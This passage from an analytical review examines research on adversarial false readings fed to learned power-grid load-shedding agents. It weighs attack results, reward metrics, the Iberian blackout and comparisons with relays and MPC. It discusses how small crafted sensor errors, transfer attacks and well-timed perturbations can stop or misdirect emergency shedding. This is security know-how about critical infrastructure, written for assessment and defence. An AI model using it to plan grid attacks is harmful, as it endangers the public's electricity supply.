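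The third metric, the average modification of the observation, measures the size of the false changes. The fourth is the average time needed to calculate those changes, which affects whether an attacker could keep up with a working agent.

### How large were the false readings?

In the white-box tests, the average modification was 0.060 for all ten attacks. Agreement to three decimals suggests that the researchers fixed this size in advance to make the attacks comparable. They define the metric as the l₁ norm of the change, meaning the sum of the absolute changes in all the readings, but the definition does not make clear whether they then divided that sum by the number of readings. The physical meaning of 0.060 depends heavily on whether they did.

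If 0.060 is the total change for one decision, it averages less than 0.001 p.u. across 70 readings. At 345 kV, a common transmission voltage in the United States, that is about 0.3 kV, which no operator would notice. If 0.060 is instead the average change per reading, the error at 345 kV is about 21 kV. A true voltage of 0.85 p.u. could then appear as 0.91 p.u., hiding a clear violation of the 0.90 p.u. requirement.

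A rough calculation favours the larger figure for the gradient-sign attacks. If an agent worked like a weighted sum, 70 matched errors totalling 0.060, the smaller figure, would shift its output by 0.060 times the average size of a weight. Random errors of 1% would typically shift it by at least 0.01 × √70, or about 0.084, times that average. The attack would then have moved the agent less than ordinary instrument noise does, and such noise changed no decisions in the scenario that Huang and colleagues reported. Neural networks are not weighted sums, and theirs was a different agent, but it would still be surprising if an attack weaker than noise caused a tenfold loss of reward.

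The saliency-map attacks fit the larger figure less well. They are meant to alter few readings, but an average change of 0.06 over 70 readings adds up to 4.2. If the attacker concentrated that on 20 readings, each would be wrong by 0.21, which is an obvious error for a voltage. A total of 0.060, such as two readings wrong by 0.03 each, seems more natural for these attacks. Neither interpretation fits all ten well.

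The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how small a damaging error can be. If the average change was 0.06 p.u. per reading, the attacks were several times larger than the noise in earlier tests, and their size may explain part of their effect. Wan and colleagues report no trial with random errors of the same size, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of choosing the errors carefully.

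### Results with full knowledge of the agent

Without an attack, the SAC agent had an average reward of −2,301 and a bad recovery ratio of 0.007. The table gives its results under attack.

| Method | Reward, conventional | Reward, recovery-targeted | Bad recovery, conventional | Bad recovery, recovery-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | −5,778 | −17,202 | 0.009 | 0.269 |
| Iterative | −5,719 | −27,158 | 0.009 | 0.394 |
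| Iterative with momentum | −7,114 | −22,988 | 0.009 | 0.369 |
| Saliency map | −9,538 | −23,471 | 0.009 | 0.362 |
| Saliency map with momentum | −9,539 | −23,461 | 0.009 | 0.361 |

An attack's target mattered far more than its method. Conventional attacks made the reward 2.5 to 4.1 times worse but barely changed the bad recovery ratio, which suggests that the agent still restored voltage but cut more load than it needed to. Attacks that targeted voltage recovery made the reward 7.5 to 11.8 times worse and left voltage too low 27% to 39% of the time.

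This is the most informative comparison in the study. The false changes were the same size in both sets of attacks, so the comparison holds whatever 0.060 means physically. It also partly makes up for the lack of a trial with random errors, because if the size of the errors alone had caused the failed recoveries, the conventional attacks should have caused them too.

Repeating the gradient calculation in small steps made the attack stronger only when it had a target. The untargeted iterative attack did no more damage than the one-step version, while the recovery-targeted one lowered the reward from −17,202 to −27,158. The agent's response may not change linearly as the attack pushes it toward shedding nothing, so a single gradient calculated at the true state would point slightly the wrong way. Adding momentum weakened the iterative attack by about 15%. Adding it to the saliency-map attack,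 which the paper presents as a new method, made almost no difference on the SAC agent.

The paper's text gives the average rise in the bad recovery ratio across the five recovery-targeted attacks as 35.78%, but the values in its table give a rise of 34.4 percentage points. The ratio averages 0.351 under those attacks and is 0.007 without an attack. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

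### Why a tenfold loss of reward is not ten times the harm

The recovery-targeted attacks lowered the average reward to −22,856, about ten times the loss without an attack. The reward includes a large fixed penalty for a failed recovery, so a tenfold loss does not mean that ten times as many customers lost power or that voltage fell ten times as far.

The distortion is large with the 2019 weights. If one bus stays at 0.85 p.u. for four seconds after the fault is cleared, the agent loses 780 points for low voltage. After that, a fixed penalty of 1,000 points per decision replaces the formula, so the agent loses more in the next tenth of a second than in the previous four seconds. For a bus at 0.94 p.u., barely below the requirement, the agent loses only 65 points over the same four seconds, but then incurs the same 1,000-point penalty at every decision.

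Low voltage alone could hardly have produced the scores in the table. With the same weights, even holding four buses at 0.70 p.u. for four seconds would subtract only about 8,800 points, a third of the −27,158 under the strongest attack. Unless Wan and colleagues changed the weights substantially, the fixed penalty probably makes up most of that score. In that case, the average reward mostly reflects how often recovery failed and contains little information about how severe the failures were.

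Early termination also makes the scores harder to interpret. The agent collects no more penalties once the simulator stops an episode, so the score of a failed episode depends on when it was stopped. Because the simulation ends there, the experiment shows that the agent missed the standard, but not whether a voltage collapse would have followed. The motors' thermal protection might have disconnected them a few seconds later and let the voltage recover, or the low voltage might have spread to neighbouring buses.

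The bad recovery ratio does not depend on the penalty and is the better measure, but it also averages over different emergencies. An episode in which voltage never recovers ends soon after the four-second limit, with voltage below the standard for perhaps three-quarters of the episode. A mean ratio of 0.394 could therefore occur if voltage never recovered in about half the episodes and recovered normally in the rest, or if recovery was long delayed in most of them.

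The number of episodes that needed load shedding also matters. In the 2019 tests, 462 out of 960 did. If Wan and colleagues used a similar mix, the attacks had nothing to prevent in about half the episodes, and a mean of 0.394 would imply that the agent failed in nearly all the others. The paper's account of its results does not include the share of episodes that needed load shedding, the number of test episodes, or any measure of how much the results varied between episodes.

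### Attacks on agents the attacker does not know

In the second part of the experiment, Wan and colleagues used a transfer attack, giving the PPO and DQN agents false readings calculated against the SAC agent. The table compares the results with the white-box figures. Each reward figure is the added loss relative to that agent's score without an attack. The first row comes from the averages above, and the other two are the published figures, which appear to use the same measure.

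| Agent under attack | Attacker knows its weights | Added loss of reward | Rise in bad recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Yes | 8.9 times | 34.4 points |
| DQN | No | 8.46 times | 27.25 points |
| PPO | No | 3.71 times | 14.98 points |

Keeping an agent's weights secret therefore protected these agents only partially. Relative to its normal score, the DQN agent lost nearly as much reward under the transferred attack as the SAC agent lost under the white-box attack, in which the attacker had full knowledge. The gap between the two agents was larger in the bad recovery ratio, and the transferred attack did less damage than the white-box attack in the one episode where the paper plots the DQN agent's voltage.

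The saliency-map attacks transferred better than the gradient-sign attacks, although the iterative gradient-sign attack did the most damage to the SAC agent. Repeated steps also made attacks transfer less well in the tests on image classifiers. A saliency-map attack concentrates on the most influential readings, and agents that have learned the same task may well rely on the same ones, such as the latest voltage at a controlled bus.

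Wan and colleagues compared how the same false readings, calculated against a SAC agent, affected a DQN agent and a PPO agent. They concluded that false readings transfer better from agents with continuous actions to agents with discrete ones than in the opposite direction. Their experiment cannot support this, because they never tested the opposite direction, which would require giving the SAC or PPO agent false readings calculated against the DQN agent.

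Even the smaller claim, that agents with discrete actions are easier to mislead, rests on one agent of each kind. It is somewhat plausible, because a DQN agent cuts either 20% of a bus's load or nothing, so a small shift in its estimates can cancel the whole cut, while the same shift might only reduce a PPO agent's cut from 20% to 15%. But the two agents also differ in how they learned and how well they performed without an attack. If the DQN agent normally lost very few points, the same added loss would be a larger multiple of its usual loss, and the text gives the multiples without the underlying rewards.

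The attacker in these experiments also knew a good deal about the target, because all three agents had learned the same task on the same simulated grid, with the same buses and the same reward. The false readings still worked when the algorithm changed, but the experiments did not test whether they would work if the attacker's model of the grid differed from the real one.

### What the experiment leaves untested

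Using "shed nothing" as the target in every state was a simplification, because an attacker could sometimes do more damage by letting the agent shed load in the wrong place or too late. Customers would then lose power and voltage would still stay low.

In a severe emergency, this would add little to the measured loss. With the 2019 weights, the penalty is 60 points for a useless 40 MW cut and 1,000 points per decision for a failed recovery. The simplification matters more in mild emergencies, where voltage recovers on its own and an attack that chose its target separately in each state could cause needless cuts. An attacker with the same budget could therefore do at least as much damage as the published results show.

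The experiment also used a single small grid with three controlled buses, where preventing every cut takes only three wrong outputs. On a larger grid, the attacker would have to mislead the agent about many more buses or find the few that matter. But a larger grid also has more readings, so by the ε·m·n argument, small errors can add up to a larger effect. It is therefore unclear whether a larger grid would be easier or harder to attack.

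Two agents trained with the same algorithm can also end up with different weights and weaknesses, because training starts from random weights and includes random actions. Wan and colleagues do not report results for repeated training runs, so the differences between SAC, PPO and DQN may partly reflect the particular agents they used. The experiment did not include the newer designs that use graph networks or a separate agent for each area.

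Another limitation is that keeping each false reading within its own range does not ensure that the readings are physically consistent with one another. Wan and colleagues left physical constraints to future work, and the three of them later addressed the subject with other researchers in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). That study covers security-constrained optimal power flow, the task of choosing low-cost generator outputs that still keep the grid safe if a component fails. Because this task is part of normal operation, the study does not establish how well physically consistent attacks would work on emergency load shedding.

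### Other emergency controls

No other group appears to have published a replication of the load-shedding attacks by October 2026. There is also no known attack of this kind on learned under-frequency load shedding or on learned generator tripping, which disconnects generators after a fault to keep the others running in step.

Dynamic braking would be a natural next experiment, because the RLGC platform already includes it. After a fault, generators can speed up and lose synchronism, meaning they no longer turn in step. A dynamic brake is a large resistor that briefly absorbs the surplus energy. Huang and colleagues trained an agent to switch a 400 MW brake on and off in a simulated grid with four generators. The agent's input is each generator's speed and rotor angle over the last four snapshots, or 32 numbers in all.

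Without the brake, this grid could withstand faults of up to 0.583 seconds. With the trained agent controlling the brake, it remained stable in all 220 test scenarios, which included faults of up to 0.7 seconds. In faults longer than 0.583 seconds, stability depended on the agent's decisions to switch the brake on or off, so false readings that kept it off would have much the same effect as a recovery-targeted attack on load shedding. The 2019 noise test does not show how the agent would respond to errors chosen to keep the brake off.

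### Attacks on slower grid controllers

Researchers have also attacked learned controllers for several less urgent tasks. These studies make it less likely that the load-shedding result is peculiar to one experiment, but they can't confirm its numbers. A controller that continuously regulates voltage or frequency can often reverse a mistake moments later, whereas a load-shedding agent has only a few seconds to act and can't reconnect the load it has cut or restart a stalled motor.

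Voltage control on distribution networks, the local grids that supply homes and businesses, is a closely related task. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) used projected gradient descent to construct white-box attacks on a learned controller. This iterative method moves the readings back within the budget whenever a step takes them outside it. They argue that earlier work on voltage control typically considered only random or black-box disturbances. They used the attacks mainly to train a more robust agent.

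*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares targeted and untargeted false readings fed to a learned energy controller. The comparison is relevant because the choice of target made such a difference in the load-shedding experiment.

Two studies concern load-frequency control, which keeps the grid's frequency near its normal value by adjusting generator output. *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers* (2025) examines agents that work with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, the standard type of feedback regulator. It describes these agents as inherently vulnerable to attackers who do not know their internal parameters.

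In the other study, *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) used random errors instead of computed ones. They divided the 39-bus system into three areas, each with its own agent, and falsified two of the five numbers that the first area's agent reads: the area's frequency deviation and the power it exchanges with its neighbours. The errors had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Control in the first area deteriorated severely, and the disturbance spread to the other two.

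That seems to contradict the 2019 finding that random noise of 1% did not affect a load-shedding agent. The difference may be that the load-shedding agent reads voltage, which is normally close to 1.0 p.u., so an error of 0.01 is relatively small. A frequency deviation is normally close to zero, so an error of 0.02 may be larger than the true signal. The frequency-control agent's observation also includes a running total of past control errors. After the attack ended at 60 seconds, this total still contained the effects of the false readings, and control took several more seconds to recover. The load-shedding agents have a similar but limited memory. If the attacker had altered the stored record itself, a false voltage could remain among their snapshots for several decisions.

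*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) tested a wider range of attacks on a DQN agent that regulates voltage and frequency in a microgrid, a small grid that can operate on its own. Besides false measurements, the researchers simulated backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker can trigger later, and reward poisoning, which falsifies the rewards an agent learns from. Conventional monitoring missed some subtle manipulations that considerably degraded control. Very large sensor errors left the controller unable to observe the grid at all, but they were easier to detect. Attacks that combined false measurements with interference in the agent's commands had severe effects and made voltage and frequency temporarily unstable.

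Some attackers change the grid instead of the readings. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked several winning agents from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in operating a simulated transmission grid. They trained another agent to disconnect power lines at damaging moments, and it succeeded both with and without knowledge of the winning agents' internal parameters. The winners had performed well under the competition's ordinary conditions, much as the load-shedding agents had under random noise.

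In *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024), the attacker falsifies the temperature sensors of internet-connected heating and cooling equipment, which changes how much power the equipment draws at the grid's most unstable bus. A learned agent responds by adjusting the thresholds at which existing voltage protection acts. The researchers trained the attacker and agent against each other and ran the result in real time with hardware in the loop (physical equipment connected to the simulation). The agent's task is close to load shedding because it helps decide when voltage protection acts. However, the false data go to the heating and cooling equipment, and the agent responds to a real change in load.

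## Do the attacks cause too little, too late or too much shedding?

In one simulated experiment, false readings made a load-shedding agent shed too little. Other false readings in the same experiment appear to have made it shed too much, although none of the metrics measured how much load was cut. No known experiment isolates the harm of shedding too late. The three errors damage a grid in different ways, and an agent may make more than one in a single emergency.

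### Too little shedding

The recovery-targeted attacks in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* pushed an agent towards shedding no load. Voltage then stayed below the recovery standard 27% to 39% of the time, compared with 0.7% without an attack. These figures measure failed recovery rather than the amount of load shed. Too little shedding is still by far the most likely cause, because the attacks were designed to produce it and untargeted attacks of the same size caused hardly any failures. In some episodes, the agent may have shed load too late or at the wrong bus.

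If no load is cut, the stalled motors stay connected and hold the voltage down, and the slower action of tap changers can then make things worse. Tap changers are fitted to the transformers between the transmission grid and local networks, and adjust the ratio between the two voltages to keep the customers' side near normal. They restore the local voltage by drawing more current from the transmission grid, which lowers that grid's voltage further. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American electricity research institute, describes how this can speed up a collapse and gives the 1978 blackout in France as an example.

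For example, simple electric heaters at 0.85 p.u. draw 85% of their normal current and about 72% of their normal power. If the tap changer brings their voltage back to 1.0 while the transmission grid stays at 0.85, they draw full power again, and the load reduction caused by the low voltage is lost. The current on the transmission side rises to 1/0.85, or 118% of normal, which is 38% more than before the adjustment.

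Tap changers usually wait tens of seconds before they move, so that they don't respond to every brief dip. Wan and colleagues' simulator stopped a failed episode after about four seconds of low voltage, too soon for tap changers to move. The strongest attack's 39.4% is therefore the share of time with inadequate voltage, not the probability of a blackout.

### Too much shedding

The conventional attacks, which did not aim to stop recovery, lowered the agent's average reward from −2,301 to between −5,719 and −9,539, but voltage was below the standard only 0.9% of the time. If voltage hardly changed, most of the extra loss should come from the reward's other two penalties, for load cut and for invalid orders. Both suggest heavy shedding, since an order becomes invalid only after the agent has cut all the load at a bus.

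The 2019 reward weights allow a rough check of this inference. The table assumes an episode of ten seconds, or 100 decisions, and gives the largest loss of reward that each explanation could account for. The attacks reduced the agent's reward by between 3,417 and 7,237 points.

| Possible source of the loss | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|
| Deeper voltage dips, even with eight buses at zero | 1,800 points |
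| The fixed penalty for failed recovery | 900 points |
| Cutting all load at the three controlled buses, counted once | 1,340 points |
| An invalid order at every bus and every decision | 900 points |
| An extra 40 MW cut, counted again at every decision for eight seconds | 4,800 points |

Low voltage can't explain the loss. Voltage was inadequate 0.9% of the time, or for about one decision per episode, so the penalties could only be small, however deep the dip was. Although 0.9% is an average, it can't include many failed episodes. If a failed episode spends three-quarters of its time below the standard, the rise from 0.7% to 0.9% corresponds to about one failure in 375 episodes.

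Excess shedding can't explain it either if each cut counts only once, as in the 2019 formula. The three controlled buses carry about 890 MW in the standard version of the 39-bus system, so even disconnecting every customer there would lower the score by only about 1,340 points. But Wan and colleagues define the penalized quantity as the "total load shedding" at a bus at a given time, which may mean everything cut so far. An extra 40 MW would then subtract 60 points at every later decision, or 3,420 points in less than six seconds. The agent's score without an attack, −2,301, also fits this reading better, because a score that low is hard to reach if voltage is nearly always adequate and each cut counts once.

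Needless shedding is therefore the most likely explanation, but the amount is very uncertain. Longer episodes or different weights would change all of these estimates. If cuts count repeatedly, the agent would also lose points by cutting the same load earlier, although it would lose only 180 points by making a 40 MW cut 0.3 seconds earlier. Publishing the megawatts cut in each episode, with and without the attack, would settle the question.

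A needless cut harms the customers who lose power as much as a necessary one does, but doesn't help the rest of the grid. It may also remove generation, because many local feeders now include rooftop solar panels, which go off with the customers. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that European investigators recommended redesigning emergency schemes to avoid disconnecting solar generation.

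### How shedding can raise voltage too far

Excess shedding can also cause overvoltage. Bialek (2026) explains why in *Iberian blackout*, a set of lecture slides from Imperial College London. A transmission line's capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, which changes little, while its inductance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current, which changes a lot. When load is lost, the current falls, so the line absorbs less reactive power but produces almost as much as before, and the voltage rises.

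Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 60. If shedding halves the current, the line absorbs only 15 and has a surplus of 45. The disconnected customers also stop absorbing reactive power. Generators and other equipment can usually absorb the surplus. If they can't, voltage may keep rising until protective devices disconnect generators to prevent damage.

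The same effect makes load shedding useful when voltage is low but dangerous when voltage is already normal or high. An under-voltage scheme with accurate readings would not normally shed load in the latter case, but falsely low readings could make it do so. The attack experiment would not have revealed the resulting overvoltage, because any voltage above the required minimum counts as satisfactory in both the reward and the bad recovery ratio.

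### Load shedding in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, automatic schemes in Spain and Portugal shed load while voltage was already too high, and the whole Iberian grid collapsed within seconds. The event is evidence only about shedding at high voltage, not about attacks. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* quotes the board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, as saying that nothing in the investigators' findings pointed to a cyber-attack. The schemes were also conventional ones that respond to falling frequency, and none used a learned controller.

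Operators had been damping oscillations, which are swings in power and voltage across the grid. They reconnected lines and reduced exports to France, and both steps left the lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) give the sequence that followed:

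| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of overvoltage, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 | Automatic schemes shed load as frequency falls |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
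| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

Many of the lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection pushed voltage higher, which caused more generators to disconnect. Load shedding can't have started the cascade, because before the schemes shed any load, voltage on the 400 kV grid had passed 435 kV (about 1.09 p.u.) and Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation.

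Accounts differ on whether the shedding made the cascade worse. ENTSO-E concludes that it could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by load and generators, but doesn't attribute this to the shedding. Bialek, however, says the cuts inadvertently removed reactive power consumption and unloaded the lines further, which raised voltage and disconnected more generators. The Spanish government's report said only that shedding may have contributed to the voltage rise, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

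Based on experience from other grids, EPRI says that load shedding triggered by low frequency tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up the collapse on grids with too little voltage control. It doesn't present this as a finding about Spain. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in how people explain the blackout, sponsored EPRI's review. But the basic physics doesn't depend on their interests, and Bialek and the Spanish government, in its report, reason in the same way.

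There is therefore good evidence that load shedding slowed the fall in frequency caused by the loss of generation, but the size of this effect is not well established. The published accounts do not show whether the grid could have survived with less shedding, or with shedding in different places.

An earlier disturbance in Spain in 2021 resembles the load-shedding task more closely because it began with low voltage. According to Power Magazine, voltage in the north-east fell as low as 337 kV on the 400 kV grid. In response, equipment that absorbs reactive power switched off, links to neighbouring grids disconnected, and under-frequency relays shed load. Voltage then rose to as much as 450 kV, or 1.125 p.u., which contributed to the loss of generators. Shedding was only one of the causes of the rise, but the case shows that voltage can go from too low to too high within one emergency.

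The idea that a misled load-shedding agent could set off a cascade like this is still theoretical. The attacker would have to make the agent cut a lot of load on a grid already short of capacity to absorb reactive power. In the 39-bus experiments, the agent controlled about 890 MW of roughly 6,100 MW of load, and no known study has tested whether cutting all 890 MW at the wrong time would disconnect a generator.

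### Too late

More motors stall while the agent delays shedding load, so a cut that would have been large enough 0.2 seconds after the fault may be too small at 0.6 seconds.

Under the recovery standard, an agent that decides every 0.1 seconds gets about three decisions after the fault is cleared before voltage must reach 0.80 p.u., five before it must reach 0.90 and fifteen before it must reach 0.95. Motors can stall within tenths of a second, so misleading the agent for just three decisions could turn a brief voltage dip into a delayed recovery. Zhang and colleagues list timeliness as one advantage of their learned controller over relays, and an attack of this length could remove that advantage.

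The effect may also outlast the attack. The 2019 agent bases each decision on ten snapshots. If false readings enter that record, each one stays in the input for the next nine decisions, so three false snapshots could influence decisions for 1.2 seconds in total. Their influence depends on how much weight the agent gives to older readings, and an agent that relies mainly on the latest voltage would recover sooner.

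The reward is a poor measure of delay. With the 2019 weights, half a second of delay at 0.85 p.u. can lower the reward only slightly more than shedding 40 MW does, if voltage then recovers. The reward therefore changes little until the delay causes a failure and the fixed penalty applies.

The bad recovery ratio measures delay better. Spending half a second below the standard in a ten-second episode adds 0.05 to the ratio, 25 times the rise that the conventional attacks caused. Those attacks therefore delayed recovery very little on average. The recovery-targeted attacks raised the ratio far more, but their averages don't separate late recoveries from failed ones.

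Wan and colleagues also falsified readings at every decision, so they did not test a short attack. They cite one result on timing, from *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), in which Lin and colleagues attacked agents that play video games. By choosing when to attack, Lin and colleagues did as much damage as FGSM while altering the observations at only 25% of time steps. Well-timed attacks may be at least as effective in load shedding, where the important decisions all fall within a second or two.

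Researchers could easily test the harm from delay directly in simulation. They could falsify readings for a fixed number of decisions after a fault, restore the true readings, and record when the agent first cuts load and how much it cuts in total. Without such results, the harm remains an inference from how motors behave and how short the deadlines are.

### When the assessment of stability is wrong

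Engineers have proposed learned models that predict from measurements whether a grid is about to become unstable. If a control scheme starts emergency action only when such a model predicts instability, a wrong prediction can make it shed load too late or unnecessarily, even if the agent that chooses the cuts works perfectly.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability analysis, robustness verification, and mitigation strategy*, attacked models that assess short-term voltage stability, meaning whether voltage will recover in the seconds after a fault. They computed changes to the inputs that were too small to notice but made the models give the wrong assessment. In simulation, the attacks threatened the models whether or not the attacker knew their internal parameters. The researchers also proposed an empirical index of how well a model withstands such changes. Their experiments tested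 only the assessment, so the consequences for load shedding are an inference.

If the model classifies an unstable grid as stable, the scheme sheds no load until a later assessment corrects the mistake. That delays the shedding, and if the mistake persists, the grid gets too little or none. If the model classifies a stable grid as unstable, the scheme disconnects customers unnecessarily. A robustness index that pools both kinds of mistake would not show which harm to expect.

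Accurate readings a moment later can reveal an instability that the model missed, but they can't undo a load cut, because utilities don't reconnect load within seconds. Suppose the model makes an assessment every 0.1 seconds and an attack on each one has an 80% chance of success. If the attacks succeed independently, the chance of hiding a real instability through three assessments in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%. The chance of causing at least one false alarm in three assessments is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. In practice, successive assessments use similar measurements, so the chances would not be independent and the gap between these two probabilities would be smaller. The same asymmetry applies to a load-shedding agent that receives false readings directly. Designers can reduce the risk of false alarms by requiring several assessments in a row to predict instability, but waiting for each extra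 assessment may take too long in a real emergency.

In *Deep learning-based framework for real-time transient stability prediction*, Kesici, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in models that predict whether generators will stay in step after a fault (transient stability). Their attack needed no model of the grid. It used data to find the measurements the predictions were most sensitive to, and falsifying those measurements made the predictions significantly less accurate. They tested their framework, which also includes defences, on the 39-bus system and a 127-bus system. Generators that lose synchronism require different emergency actions from motors that stall, so a wrong prediction would more likely affect generator tripping or dynamic braking than under-voltage load shedding.

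## Would conventional controllers fail under the same false readings?

False measurements can cause errors in any controller that acts on them, so the damage done to load-shedding agents is not by itself evidence against learned controllers. One view is that the weakness lies in the measurements, and that relays or model predictive control (MPC) would also fail if given false readings. Another is that trained networks magnify small errors that would barely affect a simpler controller. No known study has tested which view is right for load shedding. In the closest experiment, on a different grid task, false readings harmed two learned controllers far more than they harmed MPC.

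### A relay and an agent at 0.84 p.u.

Suppose an under-voltage relay is set to disconnect load when the voltage at its bus falls below 0.90 p.u., and the true voltage is 0.84. To stop the relay from disconnecting load, an attacker must raise its reading by more than 0.06 p.u. and keep it there. The relay compares one reading with one threshold, so an error of 0.01 p.u. in the reading changes the difference between them by exactly 0.01 p.u.

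Like this relay, the 40-reading agent from the earlier example sheds load below 0.90 p.u. when all its true voltages are equal. At 0.84 p.u., its score is 0.11, which is 0.06 above the level at which it would stop shedding. But if an attacker chooses the sign of each error based on the sign of that reading's weight, the score moves by seven times the size of each error, so errors of 0.009 p.u. in all 40 readings are enough to stop the agent from shedding load.

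The order reverses if the attacker can falsify only one reading. The agent's largest weight is 0.20, so a single false reading would have to be off by more than 0.30 p.u., which means it would show about 1.14 p.u. during a low-voltage emergency.

| | Relay | 40-reading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error needed if the attacker falsifies every reading | Just over 0.06 p.u. | About 0.009 p.u. |
| Error needed if the attacker falsifies one reading | Just over 0.06 p.u. | Just over 0.30 p.u. |
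| Load that stays connected by mistake | The relay's own | All the load the agent controls |

Which controller is easier to mislead therefore depends on how many readings the attacker can falsify. The factor of seven comes from weights chosen for the example. In a trained network, the factor varies from state to state, and researchers have to measure it.

A relay with a threshold of 0.90 p.u. is easy to fool when the true voltage is close to that value. At 0.895 p.u., an error of just over 0.005 is enough to stop it from shedding load. But an engineer can work out the whole range of possible mistakes from the relay's settings. An attacker who can shift readings by up to 0.01 p.u. can prevent a necessary cut only when the true voltage is between 0.89 and 0.90, and can cause a needless one only between 0.90 and 0.91. No comparable hand calculation exists for a neural network with 110 inputs,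 so it is less certain how large an error a learned controller can tolerate.

If an attacker misleads one relay, the relays at nearby buses still measure a low voltage and cut their own load. Blocking all shedding at buses 4, 7 and 18 would require a large enough false rise in the voltage reading at each of three relays, whereas a central agent makes all three decisions from the same set of readings. This concentration comes from central control, so MPC shares it. A learned controller can at least partly avoid it by giving each area its own agent.

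### False data against conventional schemes

There is ample evidence that attackers can exploit conventional controllers too. The survey *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (2021) describes an attack that Teixeira and colleagues devised in 2014 against conventional voltage control on a distribution network. The attacker intercepted messages between the measuring devices and the central controller, and substituted false readings that passed the checks for bad data. The controller then sent poor commands to tap changers and capacitors. In a simulation of a real distribution network, the voltage error was 2%, which is large enough to disrupt operation, according to the survey.

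Conventional load shedding has similar weaknesses. *False Relay Operation Attacks in Power Systems with High Renewables* (2021) deals with relays that disconnect generators or load when the grid's frequency, or its rate of change, leaves the permitted range. An attacker can falsify data to make these relays disconnect equipment that should have stayed on.

An attacker may not have to falsify a relay's own readings. *MISGUIDE* (2024) notes that most protection relays use local measurements, but false data sent to the central controller that regulates frequency can drive the real frequency far from normal. The relays then measure the frequency correctly and disconnect load or generators, although no fault has occurred. The safety of local relays therefore depends on the central controllers that act on the same grid, whether or not those controllers are learned.

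Some conventional load-shedding schemes are also centralized, collecting measurements from across the grid. *Mitigation of Cyber-attacks on Wide-Area Under-Frequency Load-Shedding Schemes* (2022) treats false data as a threat to such schemes and proposes one designed to withstand it. The scheme first recovers a reliable picture of the grid's state, then uses the gap between generation and demand to decide how much load to cut and where. Its designers tested it on a simulated 39-bus system. *Investigating cyberattacks against under-voltage load shedding special protection schemes* is closer to the learned agents' task, but it studies a denial-of-service attack on a communication router. Such an attack disrupts messages without falsifying their contents, so the paper does not show how the scheme would respond to false readings.

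MPC is vulnerable too, as a robotics experiment shows. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) is mainly about neural networks that control four-legged robots, and trains a second network to find damaging sequences of false readings and commands. The same method also worked in simulation against an MPC controller, with the same limits on the false values as for one of the learned controllers.

This evidence supports the view that the weakness begins with the measurements. Whether a learned controller fails at smaller errors than a conventional one is still an open question, which only a test with the same errors or the same attack budget for both can answer.

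### The nearest measured comparison

Chen, Arnold, Shi and Peisert ran such a test in 2021 on routine voltage regulation. They compared MPC with two learned controllers, one trained with PPO and the other with advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C trains a policy together with a second network that estimates how good each state is.

Chen and colleagues used a black-box attack. The attacker repeatedly sends the controller slightly different readings and compares its responses to estimate the slopes that a white-box attacker would calculate exactly. The attacker then uses these estimates to shift the readings in a harmful direction. In principle this works on anything that turns readings into commands, including MPC, which has no trained weights. Chen and colleagues limited the false changes to 5% and also ran the controllers with random noise as a baseline.

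| Controller | Average reward, no attack | Average reward, under attack | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | −1.41 | −2.44 | 1.03 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −15.44 | 12.53 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −8.21 | 6.79 |

A2C is the fairest comparison with MPC because the two performed almost equally well before the attack. Under attack, A2C lost more than six times as much reward as MPC. PPO lost the most, but it started from a worse score, so its policy may have been poorly trained.

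These figures are the best available evidence that learning adds vulnerability, but the evidence is not strong. The standard deviations are large, and a few very bad runs could account for much of an average. PPO also scored better with random noise than with accurate readings. Noise carries no useful information about the grid, so either chance differences between runs were large or the policy was poor enough for random changes to improve its score. Both explanations are reasons to doubt the exact size of PPO's loss.

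The query method may also have been less effective against MPC. The solution to MPC's optimisation problem can stay almost the same over a range of readings and then change abruptly, so slopes estimated from small changes in the readings would give an attacker little guidance. Some of MPC's apparent robustness would then reflect a weak attack, just as the hopping robot looked twice as robust to one attack as to another. But exact gradients might also have done more harm to PPO and A2C, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the table suggests.

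The 5% budget is also five times the random noise in the usual load-shedding tests, and it can move a voltage of 1.0 p.u. to the edge of the range that operators normally accept. The experiment therefore does not show that the controllers perform differently under tiny errors.
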